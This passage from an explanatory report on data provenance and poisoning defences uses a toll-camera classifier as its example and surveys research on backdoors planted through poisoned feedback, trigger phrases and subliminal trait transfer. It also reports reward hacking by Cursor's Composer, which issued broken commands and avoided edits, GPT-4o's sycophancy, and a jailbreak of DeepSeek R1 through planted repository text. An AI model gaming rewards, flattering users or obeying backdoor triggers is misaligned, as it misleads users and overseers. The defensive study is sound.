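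This guarantee does not require an honest platform or special hardware, but the verifier has to trust the cryptography and the software that translates the training rule into a form suitable for proof. The commitments must also be made before training begins. If the road authority computes the Merkle root itself and uses the platform only for training, the platform can't add an image to the set without making the proof fail.

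Proving every weight of a large model would take too much computation, so the method covers fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA at rank 8 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices) trains 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million.

Producing the proof took 16.8 seconds per training step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for texts of 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). At rank 8, one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, or nearly 15 hours of proving on one server. Checking the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. The arithmetic that the proof requires raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

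The paper does not give the name or size of the fine-tuned model, so it is hard to say what these overheads mean for a real model. It also reports results for passes of 10,000 steps, but the datasets and batch size it lists give far fewer steps per pass.

The fine-tuning study's proving times also look low compared with later work. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights on 512 tokens. Those proofs cover only the forward pass, in which the model computes its output. A full batch in the fine-tuning study contains up to 131,072 tokens, 256 times as many, and its proofs also cover the learning. The machines and proof systems differ, but not enough to explain such a gap for models of the same size. Either the fine-tuned model was much smaller or the proofs covered less of the calculation than the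 description suggests.

Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that can prove the training of all of a model's weights. It needs about 15 minutes of proving per training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network that is closer to the toll model than any language model is. If the authority trained a similar network in batches of 16, one pass through 100,000 images would take 6,250 steps, or about 65 days of proving. Training usually needs several passes, and the next month's images would arrive long before the proof of even one was ready. For modern language models, Liang and colleagues call proving the full training process prohibitively expensive.

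In their own system, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. Because the auditor picks the texts after the commitment, the trainer cannot tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The system does not prove how the model was trained, despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title. Like the authority's own tests, the audit would also miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

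### A correct run on poisoned data

Even a flawless proof of training does not show whether the data was poisoned. Suppose 200 of April's 100,000 images show lorries with a yellow sticker, and a dishonest labeller has marked them as cars. The authority hashes all the images and labels, publishes the Merkle root and sends the set to the training platform. The platform follows the plan exactly and proves that it did. The resulting model classifies lorries with the sticker as cars, but the proof is still valid because the platform trained the model on the committed data by the agreed method.

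Akgül and colleagues also prove that a run respects quotas, for example that no more than 5 per cent of the examples in a pass are medical. Such a proof relies on the tags in the dataset, so if someone has tagged a medical text as general, it counts towards the wrong quota and every check still passes. Quotas by origin would be more useful to the authority. It could then prove that no camera supplied more than 50 images, although this would not limit what the images show.

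A trusted authority's signature on the data does not change this. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a proof that links a language model's answer to a dataset authenticated by, for example, a healthcare institution. A patient could then verify that the model behind an answer was trained on the institution's records. The proof would be just as valid if the dataset already contained a poisoned record when the institution authenticated it.

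### What the authority can claim about route 7

The authority has to confirm that its platform isolates caches and signing secrets before relying on Build Level 3 to keep other jobs from interfering with training. The reports on TanStack assumed a level that the platform had not reached.

Attested hardware can also protect the record against dishonest administrators and intruders who control the rest of the machine's software. This requires the whole run, including any work on GPUs, to take place inside the protected region, and the authority has to compare every script, library, cached file and dataset with a hash from a source it trusts. The assurance case must also state that it assumes the processor has no exploitable flaw and nobody physically tampers with the machine.

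The authority cannot check the assumption about physical tampering remotely. It could train on machines in its own building, which would mean trusting its own staff instead, or rely on the data centre's contract, audits and reputation. The contract and audits are reasons to think an attack unlikely, but they do not rule one out. A zero-knowledge proof of the full run would do so without requiring trust in anyone's hardware, but at Kaizen's speed the authority could not finish the proof within a month.

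## Data bills of materials

A data bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the datasets behind a model, with their sources, versions and licences. If the road authority later discovers that a labelling firm was compromised, the inventory can help it find out which models used that firm's work. Hashes and signatures alone cannot identify those models, because the label files have not changed since delivery. A model can also learn from wrong labels even when the training platform can prove that it followed the plan exactly.

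### An inventory, not a proof

The data bill of materials is based on the software bill of materials, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes as a nested list of ingredients. The guidance allows SBOM authors to leave out files that are not code, so an SBOM for the toll model could omit all 100,000 images even if it listed every library.

A datasheet explains to human readers why and how a dataset was collected and what its known gaps are. It helps an engineer judge whether the data suits a purpose, but a program cannot reliably search hundreds of datasheets to find which datasets a particular firm labelled.

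A provenance attestation is stronger evidence than an inventory. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a bill of materials lists an artifact's contents, while signed provenance also records how it was made and is protected against tampering. A trusted platform writes the attestation during the run, whereas anyone can write an inventory, even years later from memory. This is one reason CISA wants each software inventory to include the development stage at which it was produced.

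An unsigned, unchecked inventory is only a declaration. Even when an inventory is signed, CISA treats its accuracy and completeness as separate matters that need other checks. The authority can check some entries itself, such as the training-set hash, which should match both the manifest the authority signed before training and the platform's provenance record. According to Tan and colleagues, claims about training are rarely tied to the model in this way. The labeller's name is harder to check because it comes from the authority's own delivery records.

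### Fields in SPDX and CycloneDX

The two dominant formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which comes from OWASP, a foundation for software security. Both were first made for software and now also cover datasets and models. The table shows where each format records the information that matters after a poisoning.

| Information | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `originatedBy`, `suppliedBy`, `downloadLocation` | `publisher`, `supplier`, a web address under `contents` |
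| Collection method | `dataCollectionProcess`, `sensor` | Free-text description |
| Version and hash | `packageVersion`, `verifiedUsing` | `version`, `hashes` |
| Preprocessing | `dataPreprocessing` | `formulation`, for how somebody made a component |
| Labeller | Free text or an extension | Custom properties |
| Parent datasets and models | `descendantOf` | `pedigree.ancestors` |
| Link from a model to its training data | `trainedOn` | `datasets`, in the model card |

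Neither format appears to have a dedicated field for the labeller, so two operators are likely to record the labeller differently, and a program written for one operator's inventory may miss that information in the other's.

An inventory can also follow the format and still be of little use after an attack. The conformance rules in SPDX's *Dataset* cover only licences. Each dataset needs one licence that its supplier declared and one that the inventory's author concluded was correct. The text-to-speech example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* links the model to its training data and names the older model it came from, but it gives the dataset's version only as "SNAPSHOT" and includes no hash and no contributors beyond the publisher. If the publisher retrained on new data every month, a year's dataset entries could be identical.

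### Government guidance

The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies proposed an inventory for AI in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a list of recommended elements, ten of them about datasets. These include a hash, the organisations that contributed data, the collection method, the preprocessing and labelling steps, and any source datasets. The list also recommends that a model's description name the model it started from. An operator who recorded all of this for every batch could answer most questions after a poisoning, but the list is voluntary and gives no guidance on how finely to divide a dataset.

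In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum and that some of its elements are too vague for programs to process. They propose a shorter starting list and sort dataset fields by how feasible they are today. Names, versions, hashes, licences and direct suppliers are feasible, while original sources, parent datasets and processing history are harder, often because a buyer cannot see what happened before the data arrived.

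The fields that are harder to fill in are the ones an investigator needs most after a poisoning. The road authority can fill them in more easily than most buyers because it collects the images, hires the labellers and runs the scripts itself. It still has difficulty with the public image collection and any model it downloads.

CISA and its partner agencies updated their general guidance on software inventories in July 2026. The guidance applies to AI systems too, but adds no fields for data or models. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation that covers training datasets and their provenance, though Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act does not specifically require a bill of materials.

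### The inventory for March

Suppose the authority has split the labelling between two firms since January. Each month it divides the 100,000 camera images into 100 batches of 1,000, each from 20 cameras. Firm A labels 60 batches and Firm B labels 40.

The inventory for March begins with the hash of the whole training set, the version of the cropping script and the hash of February's model, which supplied both the starting weights and the provisional labels. Below that, it has one entry per batch. Three of the camera entries and the entry for the public collection might look like this:

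| Batch | Source | Hash of images and labels | Labeller | Labels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03-041 | Cameras 801–820 | 5ac2… | Firm A | 9 March |
| 03-066 | Cameras 1301–1320 | 0d9b… | Firm B | 8 March |
| 03-067 | Cameras 1321–1340 | e417… | Firm B | 16 March |
| 03-101 | Public road images, copy of 12 January | 77f0… | The collection's publisher | 12 January |

### A recall

In early July, Firm B reports that intruders controlled its labelling system from 10 to 24 March. The authority has released six models this year, and the June model is running on the cameras. An engineer works through the inventories in four steps to find the affected versions.

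1. Search for batches that Firm B delivered between those dates. The search finds 12 batches, or 12,000 images, including 03-067.
2. Search every training set for the hashes of those batches. All 12 are in March's set. June's set also contains 03-067, because the authority reused it for its rare lorries.
3. List the models trained on those sets, which are March's and June's.
4. Follow the starting weights forward. April's model started from March's, and May's started from April's, so they may have inherited the poison without seeing a single suspect label.

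The authority should therefore distrust the models from March to June. February's model was not trained on the suspect labels, so the authority can put it back on the cameras while it investigates.

The result depends on how much detail the inventories contain. If each one lists only "toll camera images", all six look alike and the search finds nothing. Adding a hash for each month's set distinguishes the six sets but does not connect any of them to Firm B. If the inventories also name each month's labelling firms, Firm B appears in all six, so the authority has to distrust January's and February's models as well and has no model from this year to fall back on. The authority can tell that the trouble started in March only if the entries tie each batch to its labeller and delivery date.

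Chaudhuri and colleagues left open whether to record a dataset by name or item by item, a choice that matters in a recall. They note that provenance lets an operator find the impact of a malicious human rater once somebody discovers the manipulation. But the dataset attributes they list for Google's internal catalogue, which include an owner, a location and a SHA-256 hash, do not include a labeller or contributor. An investigator could use such a catalogue to find the jobs that used a dataset version, but would need another record to find which dataset versions a person or firm had labelled or contributed to.

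Batch entries have limits too. If the June team had copied 30 images from 03-067 instead of reusing the whole batch, a search for the batch's hash would have missed them, and the engineer would have needed the hashes of individual images. If a single employee at Firm B had been dishonest, an entry that names only the firm would put 40,000 labels a month under suspicion, or 240,000 since January. A code for each labeller would narrow this to that employee's work. The intruders may also have got in earlier than Firm B believes, so the authority should repeat the search over a wider range of dates.

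Clearing February's model requires the strongest assumption, which is that its inventory lists everything that went into training. Only then does a suspect batch's absence from the inventory show that the model wasn't trained on it. CISA wants software inventories to be similarly complete, so that a recipient can conclude from a component's absence that a newly reported flaw in it does not affect them. If an engineer added a folder of extra images by hand without recording it, the model could have been trained on the suspect batch even though the inventory doesn't list it.

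### How complete are real inventories?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined how much of an AI bill of materials can be filled in from public documentation on Hugging Face. They ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gathers the available information on a model into a CycloneDX inventory and scores the inventory from 0 to 100 according to how many fields it filled.

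The mean score was 54.3, which flatters the documentation. Twenty of the 100 points come from basic fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which every inventory had, and no model scored below 46.6. The separate fields are more informative:

| Field | Share of inventories |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Any training dataset | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
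| Meaningful description of the model | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Models with a linked paper did better, and 65 per cent of them named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of the rest.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although this is a standard part of a model card, so it seems unable to extract that field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect their results. The true share of models whose publishers name a dataset somewhere could therefore be higher than 39 per cent.

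The share with enough detail for a recall is probably far lower. The study counted a dataset field as filled if it held any dataset information, and its fields include neither a dataset hash nor a labeller. Even if a model got full marks, the authority might still be unable to answer its question about Firm B. The highest score was 68.7, shared by 269 models, many of them quantised copies of well-known language models.

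These results describe public documentation, and a company may keep much better internal records. But an operator who starts from a downloaded model usually has only the public record, and so may be unable to trace the model's provenance past its first parent.

### Confidentiality, privacy and stale records

Suppliers may refuse to share an inventory because it reveals trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest commercial models will lack the fields on data origin and lineage that matter for security. They want the inventory to record each gap as a known unknown. CISA goes further and asks whoever writes the inventory to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. This matters in a recall because a supplier who is withholding a labeller's name can still look it up.

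A supplier can also keep the inventory private and answer specific questions, such as whether Firm B labelled any of its data. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts or regulation could require suppliers to answer even before there is a standard format. The customer then has to trust the answer, although Friedman and Leiserson point out that contract law and penalties for false claims give the supplier a reason to be honest. For the toll cameras, this means the authority never has to share most of its sensitive records.

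Privacy is a more serious objection when the contributors are people. An inventory of who sent which messages to a chatbot would be a valuable target for thieves and could expose users even if the messages stayed secret. The operator can give each user a random code and store the list linking codes to accounts separately, under stricter access. Hashing the account name is a poor substitute, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for matches. Larger batches reveal less about each person, but the operator then has to recall more clean data along with the poison. If the operator deletes the link between a code and an account at the user's request, a later search for that account will fail. The operator should decide in advance how long to keep these links.

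An inventory also goes out of date with the next retraining. CISA expects a new one for every software release and a revised one whenever the author finds an error. Staff can't realistically write all of these by hand, so the training pipeline should produce them. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which creates a signed inventory during training with hashes of the datasets and details of the environment. The authority already has monthly manifests and delivery records, so adding about 100 entries a month should take little extra work. It should also keep the old inventories, because staff handling a recall in July would need to see what the pipeline recorded in March.

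### Faster recall, no closed route

A data bill of materials closes none of the eight routes. Firm B's intruders could have poisoned March's model even with a complete, correct and signed inventory, because an inventory does not stop anyone from training on the data it lists. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cautions that an inventory is not enough by itself and must be connected to other security tools. The authority could refuse to train on any batch without a named labeller, but a dishonest firm would still pass by giving its own name.

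The inventories help only after somebody discovers the poison. If nobody discovers the break-in at Firm B, the poisoned model stays on the cameras. Once the break-in is known, the authority can promptly withdraw the affected models, return to February's model and retrain without the 12 suspect batches. If the inventories are complete, it can also claim in its assurance case to be able to identify every model exposed to a named contributor. It can test this claim with a drill in which staff try to trace a randomly chosen past batch to the right models.

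## Poisoned data from genuine contributors

The road authority's inventory identifies the camera and labelling firm behind every batch, but it does not show whether anyone meant harm. If somebody stages a scene in front of a genuine camera, or a labeller at an approved firm lies, the images and labels still arrive with valid signatures and complete records. This is authentic poisoned input, which is harmful data that a genuine contributor sends through the normal channel and that passes every integrity and origin check.

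### Equal credentials, different intentions

Suppose Ana and Ben both work at the labelling firm and submit labels through the same website, using the same kind of account. Ana labels honestly, but Ben marks some lorries as cars. For each delivery, the authority records the labeller's code, a signature, the time and a hash of the label file. Both signatures are valid, and both hashes match their files. Unless somebody already has a reason to block Ben, a check that uses only these records must either accept both deliveries or reject both.

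Probability theory gives the same result in a more general form:

odds of dishonesty after the check = odds before × P(record | dishonest) / P(record | honest).

The fraction compares how often dishonest and honest contributors produce a record like this one. If they produce it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the check leaves the odds unchanged. A stronger signature scheme or a longer hash makes no difference, because Ben doesn't need to forge anything.

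The argument fails if the record contains something correlated with intent. Suppose each camera also reports whether anyone has opened its case, and attackers have tampered with 20 of the 2,000 cameras. If the sensor flags half of the tampered cameras and 1 per cent of the others (after routine maintenance, say), it flags 10 tampered cameras and about 20 innocent ones. A flagged camera has a one in three chance of having been tampered with, up from one in a hundred before the flag, which is a good reason to send an engineer. But an attacker who parks a car in front of the camera never opens the case, so the sensor would miss this attack, and attackers who learn which signals the authority uses can try to avoid them.

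Background checks can reduce the number of dishonest people who get an account, and Ben may hesitate to lie under his own code. Both make an attack less likely, but neither makes the provenance check better at detecting the attackers who remain.

### A staged scene

Camera 812 could work perfectly and still supply poisoned data. In a hypothetical attack, a haulier plants the yellow-sticker backdoor by having accomplices drive stickered cars past the camera day after day. The camera signs each picture, and the labellers correctly mark every vehicle as a car.

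Nothing in the signed record distinguishes these images from those of any other busy street. The only clue is that the same few vehicles appear repeatedly with the same sticker, but they might belong to a local delivery company with yellow logos.

### A chatbot user with prompts and votes

A chatbot user has even less control over the training data than the haulier, because the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a user could still change the model for everyone. Their training examples consist of a prompt, the model's answer and a vote, and the user controls only the prompt and the vote.

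The attacker words requests so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes an acceptable one, then rewards the false one when it appears. The attack needs this variation because the attacker can't reward a false answer that never appears, and a model that always gives it has little left to learn. When the researchers tested a stronger model, GPT-5, it produced the attacker's content in 43 per cent of trials, but they did not try to poison it.

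The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10 per cent were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers also measured an upper bound by writing false answers and votes approving them directly into the training data, which no ordinary user can do.

| Attacker's access and aim | Poisoned choice between two options | Poisoned answer to an open question |
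|---|---|---|
| Direct access to training data: false claims | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and votes: an invented animal is real | 51–65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| Prompts and votes: false financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Prompts and votes: insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent in the two-option tests, so a result of 51 per cent means that the model no longer tends to choose the true option, but not that it now tends to choose the false one. The financial news result is stronger, although the model already chose the false headline a third of the time before the attack.

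The false claims rarely appeared in the model's answers to open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Even when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model gave poisoned answers only 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was the exception, with 60 per cent of the model's solutions switching off a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact.

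The size of the effect also depends on the training method. The figures in the table come from KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the poisoned rate was 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent on open ones. The paper calls these effects comparable, but 11 per cent is far below the 51 or 65 per cent with KTO.

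A script assembled the attacker's examples, so the study does not show how many of them a commercial provider's filters would have removed. It does show that acceptance tests can miss the attack, since scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Origin checks would also miss the attack, which Hillel and colleagues describe as "malicious but protocol-compliant user feedback", because the feedback comes from a real account through the normal feedback button.

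### An accredited labeller who lies

A labeller has more power than a user who votes, because operators treat labels as the correct answers. When a class is rare, an attacker may need to change only a few labels, as the earlier example of Dahme's 48 relabelled trucks shows.

Many chatbot developers employ labellers to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from that model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a labeller who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The labeller wants the chatbot to obey any harmful request containing the word.

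They simulated the attack on a public set of comparisons, using models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Poisoning 212 of the comparisons (0.5 per cent) cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75 to 44 per cent when the secret word was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same even when 10 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned.

Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was much harder. The attacker had to poison about 5 per cent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, because they could no longer label the answers that the chatbot wrote during the last stage of training. Fewer poisoned comparisons were enough if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic or the developer trained for longer.

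A labeller can also promote a company or a cause without a secret word. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. These pairs amounted to 1 to 5 per cent of the original data. The poisoned reward models scored answers with the attacker's message above the originally preferred ones in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. In most experiments, one round of further training at least doubled how often the language model produced such answers.

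A reviewer reading the poisoned pairs would probably not have spotted them, since they closely resembled the clean ones in wording and meaning. One of the two datasets took its preferences from Reddit votes, so an attacker would not need a job as a labeller to influence a dataset like it.

Changing the labelling or training procedure can make these attacks harder. Rando and Tramèr point out that having one person write the prompt and another compare the answers would stop a lone labeller from both planting the secret word and rewarding the harmful answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened their attack.

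### Is 10 per cent realistic?

One user of a large chatbot could not plausibly cast ten per cent of the votes used to train it, since that would take 100,000 votes if the operator trained on a million. On a small service, ten per cent is quite plausible. If a hospital's internal chatbot collected 2,000 votes a month, one employee could supply 200 by casting ten every working day.

The number of poisoned examples may also matter more than their percentage. In the financial news test, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, about 1 per cent, and the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. They concluded that success depends mainly on the number. They did not test larger amounts of clean data, so the result does not show that 100 votes would be enough among a million.

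*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

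The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples barely changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. More data from honest contributors therefore gives little protection against this kind of attack.

Souly and colleagues tested fairly simple backdoors and did not check whether backdoors planted at the start of training would survive the full safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays near 250 for models much larger than 13 billion weights.

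Other kinds of poisoning depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption harms a language model's general performance. They found that the damage Δ, the relative increase in the model's error measure on clean text, roughly follows

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ, and adding clean data reduces it. A vandal who wants to ruin a model therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows, while an attacker who wants a backdoor may not. One plausible reason is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, so it teaches the model nothing that contradicts the backdoor.

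If the toll model behaved like Souly's language models, 250 staged images might be enough to poison it. Five cameras could supply them in a month, and they would make up 0.25 per cent of that month's images. Image classifiers may need more or fewer, so the authority should not treat 250 as a safety limit, but nor should it argue that one contributor's share is too small to matter.

### Tay and other real cases

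The people who poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 were real Twitter users sending real messages. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because these exchanges had led it to post offensive tweets. Signed messages would have proved which accounts sent them, but Tay would have learned the same things. The attackers who sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter also used the same channel as ordinary senders. Real account holders could similarly poison a filter that learns from spam reports by filing false ones.

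In a more recent case, from 2025, a single security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it. Banerjee and Aarne report that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The researcher was a genuine contributor to those repositories, so verifying the files' origin would not have revealed the problem.

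Attackers can also add text to pages that other people run. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces such text through web crawling and data preparation into the trained model. If a site accepts comments from anyone, the site's signature covers an attacker's comment along with the article.

### Products that learn from live feedback

Some companies now retrain on user behaviour within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor updated its model Composer as often as every five hours. Each cycle collected billions of tokens from user sessions and turned users' reactions into rewards. The team tested each new version for serious regressions before release.

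The post describes ways Composer exploited its rewards. At first the team discarded examples in which Composer issued a broken command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

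Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they want to get their work done, and that a reward that captures what users want will produce a better model. This is reasonable for honest users, but their post does not discuss dishonest ones. Someone who wants Composer to write insecure code can accept insecure edits on purpose. The five-hour cycle would spread the effect quickly, but it would also let the company release a correction quickly.

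User votes can make a model worse even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions after an update in April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding such behaviour in check. It began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it.

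The tests before release had looked good. A small group of users liked the new model, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the doubts of some expert testers who felt something was off. A trial like this is weak evidence that votes were not poisoned, because it measures the model partly by the same kind of vote. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

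Neither company says in its post how many votes or sessions one account may contribute to an update, so outsiders cannot judge how much influence a persistent attacker would have.

### Reading the data instead

If origin checks do not expose a dishonest contributor, the operator can inspect the data itself, which works against careless attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in an older dataset that used a strange trigger word. They then built an attack that such filters mostly miss.

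Researchers told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to about 52,000 everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like examples of concise writing, such as a temperature conversion or the name of *Jane Eyre*'s author. Other models trained on them still developed a preference for the target.

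The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite, after training on answers from Google's Gemma-3. The judge was given the target and a description of the attack. For the last column, another model reworded every answer before training.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Filtered by the judge | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
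| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean answers almost never named these targets. The judge flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as it wrongly flagged in clean data.

The paper tested 11 defences and reasonably concludes that none of them consistently stops the attack, but it is wrong to call the reductions marginal. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, rewording cut the rate for Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent, and a classifier trained on examples of the poison cut the rate for Stalin to zero. An operator would still be unwise to rely on either defence, because rewording raised the rate for the United Kingdom from 36 to 52 per cent, and the classifier needs examples of the poison, which defenders rarely have in advance.

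The attack also needs far more control than a single user has. In most of the experiments, the whole dataset was poisoned. When only some examples were poisoned, success depended on their share of the dataset, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For trigger phrases, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant across dataset sizes. The realistic attacker is a vendor who supplies a complete set of training answers.

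Testing the finished model helped in some cases. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the poisoned models directly, another model judged every time that something was wrong, but it also reached the same verdict in 30 per cent of tests on a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. They recommend combining provenance, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

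### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Phantom Transfer* builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on data the teacher generated, even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. In one experiment, a teacher that was told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Students also acquired broadly harmful behaviour from number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

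Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried the same with ordinary sentences. Their teacher rephrased statements on unrelated subjects, and a second model discarded any version that changed the meaning. A teacher with a preference for dolphins still raised the student's preference for them by 19 percentage points, and by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was weak or absent for three of the five animals.

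Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of the small added matrices that LoRA trains. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50 per cent of answers when these instructions were the same as in training, and in 13 per cent when there were none. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect, but found that its strength varied with the trait, the task and the model, and that one model did not show it.

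Evidence on defences is also mixed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks tested and presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance. Another approach, data attribution, estimates which training examples caused a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that it does not reliably filter out subliminal learning.

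Provenance can help here when reading the data cannot. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Asking a model about dolphins is much easier than finding a preference for them in 10,000 sentences about software and microscopes. The record also lets the operator find and remove everything the model wrote if it later turns out to have a harmful trait.

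This matters for retraining because a chatbot's field data contains many answers that earlier versions of the chatbot wrote. Subliminal learning has mostly appeared between copies of the same model, and such retraining creates that situation. The operator should therefore record exactly which version wrote each answer.

The record has to include the model's instructions as well as its name. In most of these experiments, the teacher was an ordinary model with an added instruction to love something, so a record of only its name would have looked harmless, and testing the model without the instruction would have found nothing. The record also has to come from the service that ran the model, because a dishonest vendor can leave out an instruction or pass off generated text as human writing. The operator can trust such a record for its own chatbot, but for a vendor's data, it has to rely on the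 vendor's honesty or on attested hardware.

### What the authority can claim about routes 1 and 4

Signing, versioning, build records and inventories do not prevent route 1 (poisoned input from a genuine contributor). The authority can claim that every camera image in the training set came from a registered camera and that it can find all the images from any one camera, but this does not show that the images are safe to learn from. To support a stronger claim, it needs other measures, such as camera inspections, searches for repeated vehicles and objects, or a limit on how much any one source can contribute.

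Route 4 (dishonest labels) also remains possible, but the authority can reduce the risk without paying two firms to label every image. Suppose someone at a different firm independently relabels a random 5 per cent of the images. If a labeller has falsified 48 labels, the sample has a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁸). A single disagreement could be an honest mistake, so the authority would have to recheck more of that labeller's work. Relabelling does not help against a staged scene, because its labels are correct.

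## Using provenance to detect, limit and remove poisoned data

The road authority can use its signed records of origin to test whether a camera's images harm the model, to limit how much any one camera can influence the model, and to remove all of a camera's images after someone finds poisoned ones among them.

### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), proposed what they believed was the first filter to use provenance against poisoning. Earlier filters tested data points one at a time, and a single point seldom changes a model enough to notice. An attacker typically controls some devices and not others, so the researchers tested all of a device's data together. For the toll cameras, the procedure would be as follows:

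1. Group the images by camera. (Firmware version or location would also work, if attackers are likely to compromise devices along those lines.)
2. Train one model on all the images and another without camera 812's.
3. Compare their accuracy on a set of images that the authority trusts.
4. If the model without camera 812 does better, drop that camera's images. Then test the next camera.

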